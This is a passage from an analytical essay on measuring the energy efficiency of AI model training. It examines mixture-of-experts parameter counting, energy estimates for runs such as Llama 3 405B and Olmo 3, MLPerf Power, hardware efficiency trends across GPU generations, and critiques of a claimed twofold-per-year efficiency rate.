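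Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. It reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Its dense equivalent is therefore a little over 6.1 billion parameters, well above its active count but well below its total. Tian and colleagues also cite an earlier model, DeepSeekMoE, that performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 405B offer a third, rougher comparison, because they were trained on similar numbers of tokens but different text.

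| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Comparable dense model (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Overcount using total | Undercount using active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.85 | 6.1 | 17.5 | 2.9× | 7.2× |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.8 | 7 | 16 | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 405 | 671 | 1.7× | 10.9× |

The total count is too high in all three cases, but it is closer than the active count, which gives Lu some support. The Pile scores lead to a similar conclusion. With an exponent of 0.048, DeepSeek-V3's logical compute predicts a loss 2% below Llama's, and its active compute predicts a loss 12% above. The measured loss was 1% above. However, these are successful designs whose developers chose numbers of experts that worked well, so they don't show that the total count would stay this close for an arbitrary design.

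Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, offer further support for total parameters. In models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters with a fixed number of training tokens, total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in (log) loss, and active parameters alone explained 64%. But predicting loss well is different from being equivalent to dense parameters. At a given total size, models that used a smaller fraction of their experts had higher loss. The fitted law is

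L ∝ N_total^(−0.052) × n_exp^(0.023) × n_topk^(−0.018)

where n_exp is the number of experts in a layer and n_topk is the number active per token.

This law gives a rough estimate of how much additional experts help when the router does use them. Doubling DeepSeek-V3's routed experts, with 8 still active, would lower the loss by about 1.9%. Growing the model to the same total size without changing the number of experts would lower it by 3.5%. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 200 times larger than any model in the fit, so the exact percentages are unreliable. It is still plausible that extra experts help, but by less than the same number of parameters added without increasing the number of experts.

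A sparse model's idle parameters sometimes don't help at all. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixture-of-experts models with 10 million active parameters did worse than their dense counterparts after 200 million training tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal amount, but better after 4 billion. Models with 20 million active parameters showed the same reversal between 400 million and 2 billion tokens. No fixed rule for converting idle parameters into dense ones could therefore fit both the short and the long runs.

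### Does sparsity leave the scaling exponent unchanged?

Lu also argues that sparsity and low precision do not change the scaling exponent κ, since κ depends only on α and β, the exponents for model size and data. The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives the formula as κ = α/(α + β), and the 2026 preprint gives the correct one, κ = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, the incorrect formula gives 0.5 and the correct one gives 0.15.

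Even with the formula corrected, the argument assumes that α and β stay the same when the architecture changes, which is the point in dispute. Tian and colleagues found that the leverage of a given mixture-of-experts design grows with the compute budget. If sparse and dense models followed power laws with the same exponent, leverage would be constant, so growing leverage implies a steeper curve for the sparse models. Switching to logical compute wouldn't change this for a design with a fixed ratio of total to active parameters, because it multiplies every budget by the same factor. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents. Lu's claim may therefore hold approximately in some settings, but it doesn't follow from the algebra.

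A related difficulty is that the derivation of κ holds C fixed. Developers of sparse models pay for the operations their chips perform, so none of them has a fixed budget of logical compute. When Tian and colleagues fixed the operations performed, they found that the best mixture-of-experts model used less computation per token than the best dense model and trained on more text. At 10²² FLOP, their fitted formulas give 44% less computation per token and 79% more tokens.

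### The dense model as a reference point

In a 2026 preprint, Lu defends the convention differently, describing the dense, uniform-precision model as a "counterfactual anchor" for measuring savings, with no prediction that real systems will be dense. In Lu's view, engineers try to preserve the loss that the dense model would have reached while using fewer resources. Without a fixed reference, people could redefine compute to absorb every improvement, and efficiency gains would become hard to distinguish from changes in accounting.

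A reference is needed, but the defence doesn't specify which dense model to use. It could be one with the same total number of parameters. C is then easy to calculate, but the unused experts still count, so efficiency can rise solely because of how compute is counted, which Lu wanted to prevent. For DeepSeek-V3, this reference would be a dense model with 671 billion parameters, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek-V3 matches the loss such a model would reach.

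Alternatively, the reference could be the dense model that reaches the same loss with the same training text. This fits Lu's description of what engineers are trying to do. It also handles the hard case of unused experts correctly, since adding them doesn't change the loss and therefore doesn't change C. For Ling-mini-beta, C would be about 6 × 6.1 billion × 1 trillion, or 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 1.05 × 10²³ using the total parameter count. However, nobody could calculate C from a model's published size alone. They would need dense comparison runs, or a scaling law fitted to them, and the result would change with the compute budget. This definition is also very close to the effective model size that Lu rejected in 2025.

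Overcounting compute by a constant factor, like a constant ratio of average to peak power, would not affect γ, but sparsity changes between generations. The ratio of total to active parameters rose from 11 in DeepSeek-V2 to 18 in DeepSeek-V3. Counting total instead of active parameters therefore adds 0.69 doublings to the measured efficiency gain between the two models, which is more than a year of progress under Moore's law. Some of that addition reflects a real benefit from the additional experts, but measuring how much requires a comparison at equal loss.

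## Measuring the time and power of a training run

Calculating training efficiency requires a run's duration and average power as well as its compute. Developers seldom publish the power, but many publish GPU-hours, which are enough for an estimate of the energy:

energy = GPU-hours × average power per chip × server overhead × cooling overhead

Meta reports that training Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours. Lu assumes the 16,000 H100 chips drew 16 MW, or 1 kW each, which gives a total energy use of 30.8 GWh. Counting only each chip's 700 W rating gives 21.6 GWh. Both totals are probably too low.

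### From GPU-hours to energy

Real workloads can draw much less than a chip's thermal design power, the rating used above. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an industry benchmark for energy use, lists relying on ratings among the common mistakes in measuring power. The size of the error depends on how busy the chips are.

The best public measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases its models openly. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They logged the chips' power more than once a second. Pretraining the larger model took about 1.05 million H100-hours and 1,423 MWh, including overheads. Without overheads, each chip drew about 650 W, or 93% of its rated power, so the rating is a fair guide for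 pretraining a large language model on H100s. It was a poor guide for the satellite-data model described in *OlmoEarth* (2025), which reports 1,933 kWh over 5,240 B200-hours, or only 370 W per chip against a rating of 1,000 W.

Morrison and colleagues multiply chip power by 1.74, a factor from Epoch AI, to account for the servers' processors, memory and fans and the network that connects the servers. They then multiply by the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The operator of Ai2's data center gave a PUE of 1.2, and the extra 0.2 is mostly for cooling. Multiplied together, the two factors come to 2.09, so more than half of the reported energy is estimated rather than measured.

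Here is Llama 3 405B under each set of assumptions:

| What the calculation uses | Power per chip | Energy | Average over a year | E (FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating only | 700 W | 21.6 GWh | 2.5 MW | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Lu's 16 MW | 1,000 W | 30.8 GWh | 3.5 MW | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Olmo 3's chip power and overheads | 1,355 W | 41.8 GWh | 4.8 MW | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Epoch AI's 22 MW | 1,375 W | 42.4 GWh | 4.8 MW | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
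| Chip rating with Olmo 3's overheads | 1,462 W | 45.1 GWh | 5.1 MW | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |

The last three rows are close together, at about twice the energy given by the chip rating alone. Lu describes 16 MW as a possible peak, but it is below the 21.7 MW average implied by Olmo 3's figures. The agreement with Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because the server factor also comes from Epoch AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives some further support. It reports that the research, development and training of the speech model Moshi took 372 GPU-years and 5 GWh, which is roughly 1.5 kW per chip. Meta's overheads could still be lower than Ai2's. For example, a PUE of 1.1 would reduce the third row to 38.3 GWh.

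Leaving out the overheads would not affect γ if they were the same for every run, but mixing sources of power figures could. A series that used chip ratings for its older runs and whole-site power for its newer ones would understate the gain in efficiency by nearly one doubling.

Idle time complicates the average. Chips do very little arithmetic while saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure). Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the power of one server during the training of an earlier Ai2 model. Its H100s averaged more than 600 W during training and just over 100 W during each save. After a failure, the run returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then at full power, but the repeated steps add nothing to the logical compute.

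Llama's training run used about 4.4 million more GPU-hours than its reported training speed seems to require. The total energy would be 41.8 GWh if the chips spent those hours repeating lost work, or 36.7 GWh if they spent all of them idle at 100 W and the overheads shrank in proportion. Idle time therefore adds an uncertainty of about 12% at most, much less than the overheads do.

### Utilization and efficiency

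Many developers report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which they can calculate from training speed alone. But MFU divides by the chip's advertised peak speed, while E divides by energy, so one can fall while the other rises.

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained models of Llama 2's design on Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, dividing the work in the best way they found for each chip. MFU fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100. The H100's peak BF16 speed is more than three times the A100's, but its memory and its links to neighbouring chips are only about 50% faster, so it spends more time waiting for data.

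The H100 still did at least twice as much useful arithmetic per second, since 3 × 40.77/59.67 ≈ 2.05. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 W and the H100 at 700 W, a ratio of 1.75. Useful arithmetic per second per watt of rated power therefore rose by at least 17%, even though MFU fell by almost a third. A developer who compared the chips by MFU would have wrongly concluded that training had become less efficient.

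### Slowing chips down to save energy

A run can also become more efficient with no change in MFU if it draws less power at the same speed. *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Perseus, a system that does this by lowering the clock frequency of some chips.

Perseus applies to a common way of training large models. Developers divide a model's layers into consecutive stages, give each stage its own chips, and pass small batches of data through the stages as on an assembly line. The layers rarely divide evenly, so chips with lighter stages finish early and wait for the others. Running those chips at full speed wastes energy.

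At the start of a run, Perseus measures how much time and energy each stage's forward and backward passes take at each clock frequency. It then plans a schedule in which every computation runs at the frequency that uses the least energy. Because this schedule is slow, Perseus shortens it in small steps, each time speeding up whichever set of computations adds the least energy. It stops when the schedule is as fast as one with every chip at full speed. In the final schedule, chips on the slowest path run fast, and the rest run only as fast as the schedule requires.

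Chung and colleagues tested it on real chips with models of 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. Their results include:

- On A100s with four stages, a small version of GPT-3 used 13.2% less chip energy, and each training step took 0.1% longer.
- The largest saving was 28.5%, with no measurable slowdown, for a 3-billion-parameter T5 language model on A40s with eight stages.
- An image model whose stages were already almost equal saved only 3.2% and ran 2.3% slower.

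For models of up to 176 billion parameters, the evidence comes from emulation, in which savings reached 30%.

Letting the run take longer can save more energy. When every computation ran at the frequency that minimized its energy use, the average saving was 16% on A100s and 27% on A40s. Slowing the chips further uses more energy because the time then grows faster than the power falls.

These percentages apply to chip energy. If the rest of the server draws as much power as before, and Olmo 3's server factor of 1.74 applies, the 13.2% saving becomes 7.6% of the whole computing system's energy. A slowdown would reduce the saving further, because the other components would run for longer.

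A limit on total chip power gives less precise control. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, limits each of its GH200 units, which combine a processor and a GPU, to about 680 W. The design allows 900 to 1,000 W, and the lower limit saves energy, according to Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips*. They also found that the software settings that trained models on text and video fastest did not always use the least energy.

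The same model on the same chips can therefore have different values of time × power, depending on how fast the operator runs it.

### Adding chips to finish sooner

More chips shorten a run, but they have to exchange more data. Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect of this exchange by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 8 to 2,048 H100s, keeping the work per chip constant. They averaged speed and power over 50 training steps, after discarding the first 10.

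The training runs used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the model. Chips have to collect the other slices before computing a layer and combine their updates afterwards. With up to about 128 chips, most of this communication can take place during the arithmetic and adds little time. With more chips, the communication takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chips sit idle until it finishes.

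When the number of chips rose from 128 to 2,048, the speed of each chip fell by 37.22%, but its power fell only from 658 to 620 W. Sixteen times as many chips were therefore only 10 times as fast, and each token took about 50% more energy. Chips use far less power while waiting for a checkpoint, about 100 W, than while waiting for other chips.

Much of this loss was avoidable. At 2,048 chips, Fernandez and colleagues also tried tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer among a few neighbouring chips, so fewer chips have to exchange slices. Speed rose by 52.60% and power rose by 30 W per chip. If that comparison is with the same 2,048-chip run, efficiency returns to within about 3% of its level at 128 chips. The 50% penalty is best read as the result of enlarging a cluster without changing how the work is divided among chips.

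The penalty is harder to avoid when the total work per training step is fixed, as when a developer wants the same run to finish sooner. With 32 examples per step, going from 16 to 256 chips reduced MFU from 40% to less than 15%, even with the best division of work at each size. Training therefore sped up at most sixfold with 16 times the hardware. If power per chip stayed constant, the run would use at least 2.7 times as much energy. Frontier training uses far more than 32 examples per step, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a run like Llama's. But in larger tests, with 512 to 2,048 chips and models of up to 70 billion parameters, MFU still fell by more than 30%.

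### Where a run begins and ends

GPU-hour figures like Meta's cover the final run that produced the released model. Before that run, developers test data mixtures and settings on smaller models, and some of their attempts fail. Olmo 3 shows how much the energy total depends on which of these stages it includes:

| What the total includes | Energy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model | 1,423 MWh |
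| All final training runs, for both model sizes | 1,947 MWh |
| Final runs, experiments and failed runs | about 10,250 MWh |
| All of the above and the generation of synthetic training data | about 12,300 MWh |

(The third row uses the carbon emissions that Morrison and colleagues report for development, converted to energy at the rate they give for the local grid.)

Experiments and failed runs, together called development, took 82.2% of the GPU-hours in the third row and about 81% of the chip energy. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues reported 459 MWh for development and 913 MWh for final runs for Ai2's earlier models, so development took about a third of the total. The 2026 paper gives this share as about 50%, which is actually the ratio of development to final runs. Development's share of the energy therefore rose from about 33% to 81%, a steeper increase than the 2026 paper suggests.

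A change like this could hide a large gain in the efficiency of final runs. The earlier project used 1.5 times as much energy in total as its final runs did, and the later project used 5.2 times as much. If E counts only the compute of the released models but includes the energy of the whole project, the efficiency of the final runs would have had to rise 3.5-fold, or 1.8 doublings, just to keep E constant. Experiments perform operations too, so it is consistent to count both their compute and their energy, or neither.

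Large companies also seem to spend more on experiments than on final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Morrison and colleagues, they found that final runs took only 10% to 23% of each company's spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, notes that chips do less arithmetic per hour in experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Final runs could therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

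Even within the final runs, logical compute is a poor measure for some stages. Olmo 3's "Think" models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes long attempts at problems and training then favours the successful ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the chips that updated the parameters processed about 18.7 billion tokens in this stage, or 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND shortcut. The final stages specific to this model, nearly all of them reinforcement learning, used 98.5 MWh. That works out to about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, roughly 1/25 of the estimate for Llama.

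Most of the gap arises because the 6ND shortcut counts only the tokens used to update the model, while writing the attempts took 87% of the energy. Energy was also wasted because the chips doing the updates were idle about 75% of the time, drawing 130 to 220 W. As developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, E will appear to fall unless they also count the operations used to generate text.

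### MLPerf Power

A standard for measuring energy does exist. MLPerf is a set of benchmarks in which companies run prescribed machine-learning tasks and submit the results for review, and MLPerf Power adds rules for measuring energy. For training, Tschand and colleagues describe rules that settle several of the choices above:

- Measurement starts and stops with the training run, at times that the software records in its log. It excludes data preparation.
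- The total includes whole servers and the network between them. Submitters may estimate the power of network switches if they explain how.
- Submitters use the monitoring equipment already in their servers or power supplies, and document its accuracy.
- The result is the energy needed to complete the task, which is power added up over the run for every component.

The total excludes storage servers and cooling that the data center provides. Tschand and colleagues also reject PUE, because reviewers can't verify it and because an efficient building could make an inefficient computer look better. The total treats cooling inconsistently, because it includes the fans inside air-cooled servers but excludes much of the power for liquid cooling, which is used outside the server.

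The benchmark lets researchers estimate γ without deciding how to count operations in a sparse or low-precision model. When two systems train the same model on the same task with the same number of tokens, the ratio of the energy they use gives the ratio of their efficiencies.

This is difficult to measure because there is little data. Of the 1,841 results that Tschand and colleagues analysed in 2024, only 12 were for training. Their main example, from version 4.0 of the training benchmark, is a short job that fine-tunes an existing model, Llama 2 70B. With 64 times as many chips, the job took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy, so efficiency fell by about 74%. The largest training systems with power measurements drew up to 500 kW, while the training run for Llama 3 405B probably drew about 40 times as much.

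## The annual rate of efficiency gains from hardware

MLPerf Power has too few training results to show a yearly trend, so published hardware trends come from chip specifications. Analysts divide a chip's peak operations per second by its rated power to get operations per joule, the unit of Lu's E, then measure how fast that number grows between generations. Most estimates for AI chips show it doubling every two to three years, slightly slower than Moore's law.

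### Two points or a fitted line

The simplest estimate applies Lu's formula, log₂(factor) / years, to two chips. With more chips, analysts plot log₂ of efficiency against release date and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and the scatter around the line gives a confidence interval.

Three Nvidia chips illustrate both methods. The dates and most of the speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware table, but the B200's speed is based on EPRI's figure that it is 127% faster than the H100.

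| Chip | Release date | 16-bit operations per second | Rated power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 400 W | 0.78 × 10¹² |
| H100 | September 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 700 W | 1.41 × 10¹² |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10¹² |

Efficiency grew by 0.37 doublings a year from the A100 to the H100, and by 0.45 from the H100 to the B200. A line fitted to all three has a slope of 0.40 doublings a year, or 32% annual growth.

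These rates depend on what counts as a release. Nvidia began shipping the B200 in late 2024, about two years after the H100. Counting from shipment lowers the rate from 0.45 to the 0.33 calculated earlier, or to 0.35 with EPRI's uncorrected gain of 62%. Shipping dates are better for γ because a chip saves no energy until someone trains on it.

The choice of dates affects the rate even more when chips are released close together. Google's TPU v6e is 67% more efficient than its TPU v5e. Google made them generally available 13 months apart, which gives 0.68 doublings a year, but Epoch AI's table lists release dates only eight and a half months apart, which gives 1.04. The v6e is also 4.6 times as fast, so if both figures describe peak 16-bit performance, it draws about 2.8 times as much power.

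The estimated rate can also depend on which chips are compared. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the most efficient accelerator at the time was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule. The B200 is 59% more efficient than the H100 but only 7% more efficient than MTIA. A trend based on the most efficient chip at each date would therefore show much slower progress than a trend based on Nvidia's chips. The Nvidia trend is more relevant to frontier training, because both versions of MTIA in Epoch AI's table are less than a fifth as fast as an H100.

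### The main estimates

EPRI's figure of 40% a year (confidence interval 30% to 60%) is based on nine chips from 2019 onwards, although the caption under the white paper's graph gives the starting year as 2016. The lower figure of 26% a year (confidence interval 23% to 29%) comes from Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023) and is based on 47 GPUs used for machine learning from 2010 to 2023.

The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference probably comes from the choice of chips and years. EPRI considers the larger sample more statistically robust but suspects that leading chips really are improving faster than the rest. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40%.

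*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started operating. Between 2019 and 2025, 16-bit operations per second per watt grew by 34% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. The power figure covers the entire data center, including cooling.

The cluster trend mostly repeats the chip trend, so it provides limited independent evidence. Where owners had not reported a system's power, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the chips, using a fixed ratio of chip power to the power of all the computing equipment. Their estimates of cooling and power-conversion efficiency improved by less than 5% a year. The cluster trend also uses peak performance, so it would not reflect any change in utilization.

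Dividing growth in performance by growth in power gives a rough check on the fitted efficiency gain of 34% a year. Pilz and colleagues found that performance grew 2.5× a year. They give growth in power as both 2.0× a year and a doubling every 13 months, which is 1.9× a year. The resulting efficiency gain is 25% to 32% a year, a little below the fitted figure but within its interval.

The record for computers in general is much longer. Koomey's law describes how the efficiency of computing hardware doubled every 1.57 years from 1950 to 2000, and it has doubled about every 2.6 years since. The efficiency of the leading machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, ranked by efficiency, grew at a similar pace of 31% a year from 2013 to 2023, according to a study that Pilz and colleagues cite.

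| Hardware | Period | Gain per year (interval) | Doublings per year (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leading AI chips | since 2019 | 40% (30–60%) | 0.49 (0.38–0.68) |
| 47 machine-learning GPUs | 2010–2023 | 26% (23–29%) | 0.33 (0.30–0.37) |
| 57 leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 34% (25–43%) | 0.42 (0.32–0.52) |
| H100 to B200, by shipping date | 2022–2024 | 26–27% | 0.33–0.35 |
| TPU v5e to v6e, by availability | 2023–2024 | 61% | 0.68 |
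| Computers in general | 1950–2000 | 55% | 0.64 |
| Computers in general | since 2000 | 30% | 0.38 |
| Most efficient Top500 machines | 2013–2023 | 31% | 0.39 |

The TPU figure is the outlier among recent estimates, but it comes from a single pair of chips about a year apart. EPRI uses the average of 26% and 40% for its forecasts, which is 33% or 0.41 doublings a year. That is a sensible central estimate for hardware if the number format stays the same.

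### What changes with the number format

Whether the B200 is more efficient than the H100 depends on the number format. In the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that dominates training, the B200's efficiency is 59% higher. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it is 35% lower, because the B200 draws 43% more power and is slightly slower. Epoch AI's table lists it at 6.2 × 10¹³ operations per second in that format, compared with 6.7 × 10¹³ for the H100.

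Switching formats partway through a series causes the opposite error. Since 2017, Nvidia's AI chips have had tensor cores, units for matrix arithmetic that are much faster than the rest of the chip. Epoch AI's table has separate 16-bit series for work with and without them. The series without them lists the H100 at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the B200 at 2.2 × 10¹⁵, an apparent 17-fold speed-up in 18 months. But the tensor-core series lists the same speed for the B200, so both B200 entries are almost certainly tensor-core figures.

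Fitted trends in speed also vary. Epoch AI reports that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning hardware from many manufacturers, including gaming cards, rose 36% a year, or 0.44 doublings. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers a narrower group from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit, or 0.70 and 0.60 doublings a year.

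None of these speed trends is an estimate of γ, because power use also rose. In the clusters that Pilz and colleagues studied, speed per chip grew 60% a year while efficiency grew 34%.

### A shorter format is a one-off gain

On paper, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the operations a chip performs per joule. EPRI's more optimistic scenario spreads that doubling over five years and adds it to the 33% baseline:

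1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.53

EPRI estimates that hardware improvements raise efficiency by 52% a year, or 0.60 doublings a year. About 0.4 of those doublings come from better chips and 0.2 from using a shorter number format.

The switch adds 0.2 doublings a year because its single doubling is spread over five years. Over two years it would add 0.5 a year, and over ten years 0.1. Once every developer has switched, it adds nothing more. Extending the 52% annual rate for a decade would therefore overestimate the gain as 66-fold, when a single doubling plus ten years of 33% annual growth gives 35-fold.

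Developers can halve the length of numbers again, from 8 bits to 4, but a 16-bit number can only be halved four times before one bit is left. If each halving doubled efficiency, the total gain would be four doublings, and the model would probably suffer long before numbers reached one bit. Still, shorter formats contributed an eightfold gain over ten years, or 0.3 doublings a year, according to the Epoch AI factors used earlier to split the growth in compute.

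The remaining gain from the 8-bit doubling depends on how many developers have already switched. In August 2025, EPRI reported that most recent models still used 16-bit training, that DeepSeek and Nvidia had each trained models at least partly in 8-bit, and that a wider switch was likely soon. For a developer like DeepSeek, the starting efficiency already includes the gain, so adding it again would count it twice.

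The gain in practice may also be less than a factor of two. EPRI warns that lower precision could harm training or reduce utilization. For example, FP8 didn't make the chips training DeepSeek-V3 noticeably faster than those training Llama.

The case for 4-bit training is less developed. Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200, have tensor cores that support NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* lists NVFP4 among the reasons for Blackwell's higher throughput per megawatt, but that throughput is for inference. Training is more demanding because rounding errors can affect every update to the parameters. Hardware support for a format is therefore weak evidence that developers will train large models in it.

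### Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

A new chip can add little efficiency when the number format stays the same. Nvidia released Blackwell Ultra in August 2025, and Epoch AI lists it at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, the same as each GPU in the GB200 system of June 2024 and 11% more than the B200. Unless it draws less power than the B200, its 16-bit efficiency is at most 11% higher. Over the 17 months between the B200's release and Blackwell Ultra's, that is no more than 0.11 doublings a year. This is well below the long-run trend, though a single mid-generation update is weak evidence about the trend itself.

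The available efficiency figures for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, come from Nvidia and describe inference. The post on performance per watt reports up to 10 times higher inference throughput per megawatt. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times the inference throughput per megawatt of the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose test Nvidia used, had yet to review those early results. Neither figure measures training operations per joule, so neither can be used to extend the trends in the table.

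### Nvidia's 45,000-fold gain

Lu supports a γ of about 2 with an Nvidia claim that inference became 45,000 times as energy-efficient in eight years. The conversion is right, since log₂(45,000)/8 ≈ 1.93 doublings a year. But chips that improve by 40% a year become only about 15 times as efficient in eight years, which leaves a factor of about 3,000 unexplained.

BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from a venture capital firm, contains a very similar comparison with enough detail to take apart. It imagines two billion-dollar data centers running a mixture-of-experts model. One uses Nvidia's Pascal chips from 2016 and the other uses Blackwell chips from 2024:

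- The Pascal site has 46,000 GPUs, draws 37 MW and generates 50 billion tokens a year.
- The Blackwell site has 11,000 GPUs, draws 21 MW and generates 1,375 trillion tokens a year.

Tokens per megawatt-year therefore rise about 48,000-fold, which BOND rounds to 50,000. Combining BOND's figures with the chip speeds in Epoch AI's table splits the gain into three parts:

| Source of the gain | Factor over eight years | Doublings per year |
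|---|---|---|
| More 16-bit operations per joule | 44 | 0.68 |
| Shorter number formats and different counting | 9 | 0.39 |
| More tokens per operation | 125 | 0.87 |
| Total | about 48,000 | 1.94 |

Only the top row resembles the chip trend, and it shows a faster rate because the comparison starts just before Nvidia introduced tensor cores. The Pascal P100 had none, and adding them gave its successor, the V100, a one-time jump to almost six times the speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

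The factor of nine comes from comparing different kinds of operations. BOND's total for the Pascal site matches the P100's 16-bit speed. Its total for the Blackwell site is equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per chip, nine times the B200's 16-bit speed, so that total must count operations in a shorter number format. Going from 16 bits to 4 would explain a factor of about four. The rest may come from counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips, as vendors sometimes do.

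The largest part, 125 times more tokens per operation, has no equivalent in training. A chip generating text must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and its arithmetic units can sit idle for most of that time. Serving many users at once, adding memory and linking chips more closely all reduce this idle time. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* also reports that software brought an improvement of up to 5× on DeepSeek V4 in one month. The 2016 chips also start from a very low base because Nvidia did not design them for such a model. Large training runs already reach 30–40% of their chips' peak speed, so even perfect utilization would make them only about 2.5 times as efficient, by EPRI's estimate.

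Nvidia claims much smaller efficiency gains for training than for inference. *As global AI energy usage mounts, Nvidia claims efficiency gains*, a news story republished by GIXtools, reports a claimed 2,000-fold reduction in training energy over ten years and a 100,000-fold reduction in the energy used to generate tokens, equivalent to 1.10 and 1.66 doublings of efficiency a year. For the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia advertises a 30-fold gain in inference but a fourfold gain in training.

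Even the rate claimed for training is more than twice the chip trend, and changes in number format probably account for some of the difference. In The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 1000x Improvement in Single GPU Performance on AI Inference*, Nvidia's Bill Dally attributes a factor of 16 in the thousandfold speed-up to simpler number formats, which is four of about ten doublings. A γ of 2 therefore has little support as a hardware rate for training, and 0.4 has much more.

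### Physical limits

Chips can't become more efficient forever, because moving data and switching transistors both take energy. EPRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2023) that microprocessors of the current kind could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient, with a median of 200. Here is how long each margin would last at a constant rate, counting from 2023:

| Efficiency growth | 50-fold margin | 200-fold margin | 1,000-fold margin |
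|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a year (0.33 doublings) | 17 years | 23 years | 30 years |
| 40% a year (0.49 doublings) | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 300% a year (2 doublings) | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

EPRI concludes that these limits won't constrain efficiency gains for at least another decade, but gains could slow well before then. Koomey's rate fell from 0.64 to 0.38 doublings a year around 2000, when the limit was much further away.

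There is less room for improvement outside the chip. Epoch AI finds that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centers, so eliminating every other use of power would make a site at most 2.5 times as efficient. Perfect utilization would multiply efficiency by about 2.5 again. Together these gains would give 2.6 doublings, equal to a little over six years of chip progress at 0.41 doublings a year. No real data center could achieve either gain in full.

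A slowdown would matter beyond AI companies. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, simulated US electricity use to mid-century. In one scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or 0.43 doublings a year. In another, it rises by only 180% a decade, or 0.15 doublings a year. They found that growing demand for AI could outweigh the gains decades earlier or later, depending on how fast efficiency improves and for how long.

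Lu's faster scenarios require far larger efficiency gains than chips can provide. If hardware alone doubled efficiency twice a year, it would use up even the 1,000-fold margin by 2028.

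## The annual rate of efficiency gains from software and algorithms

Better chips add about 0.4 doublings of training efficiency a year, so a γ of 2 would have to come mostly from software. Some published rates of software progress are easily high enough, but most of them measure how quickly the compute needed for training falls, which changes C and can leave E unchanged.

### Throughput gains and algorithmic progress

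Throughput gains are software improvements that perform the same operations with less energy. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones, by moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that this saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. E rises because logical compute stays the same while energy falls. Better scheduling and faster communication between chips have the same effect.

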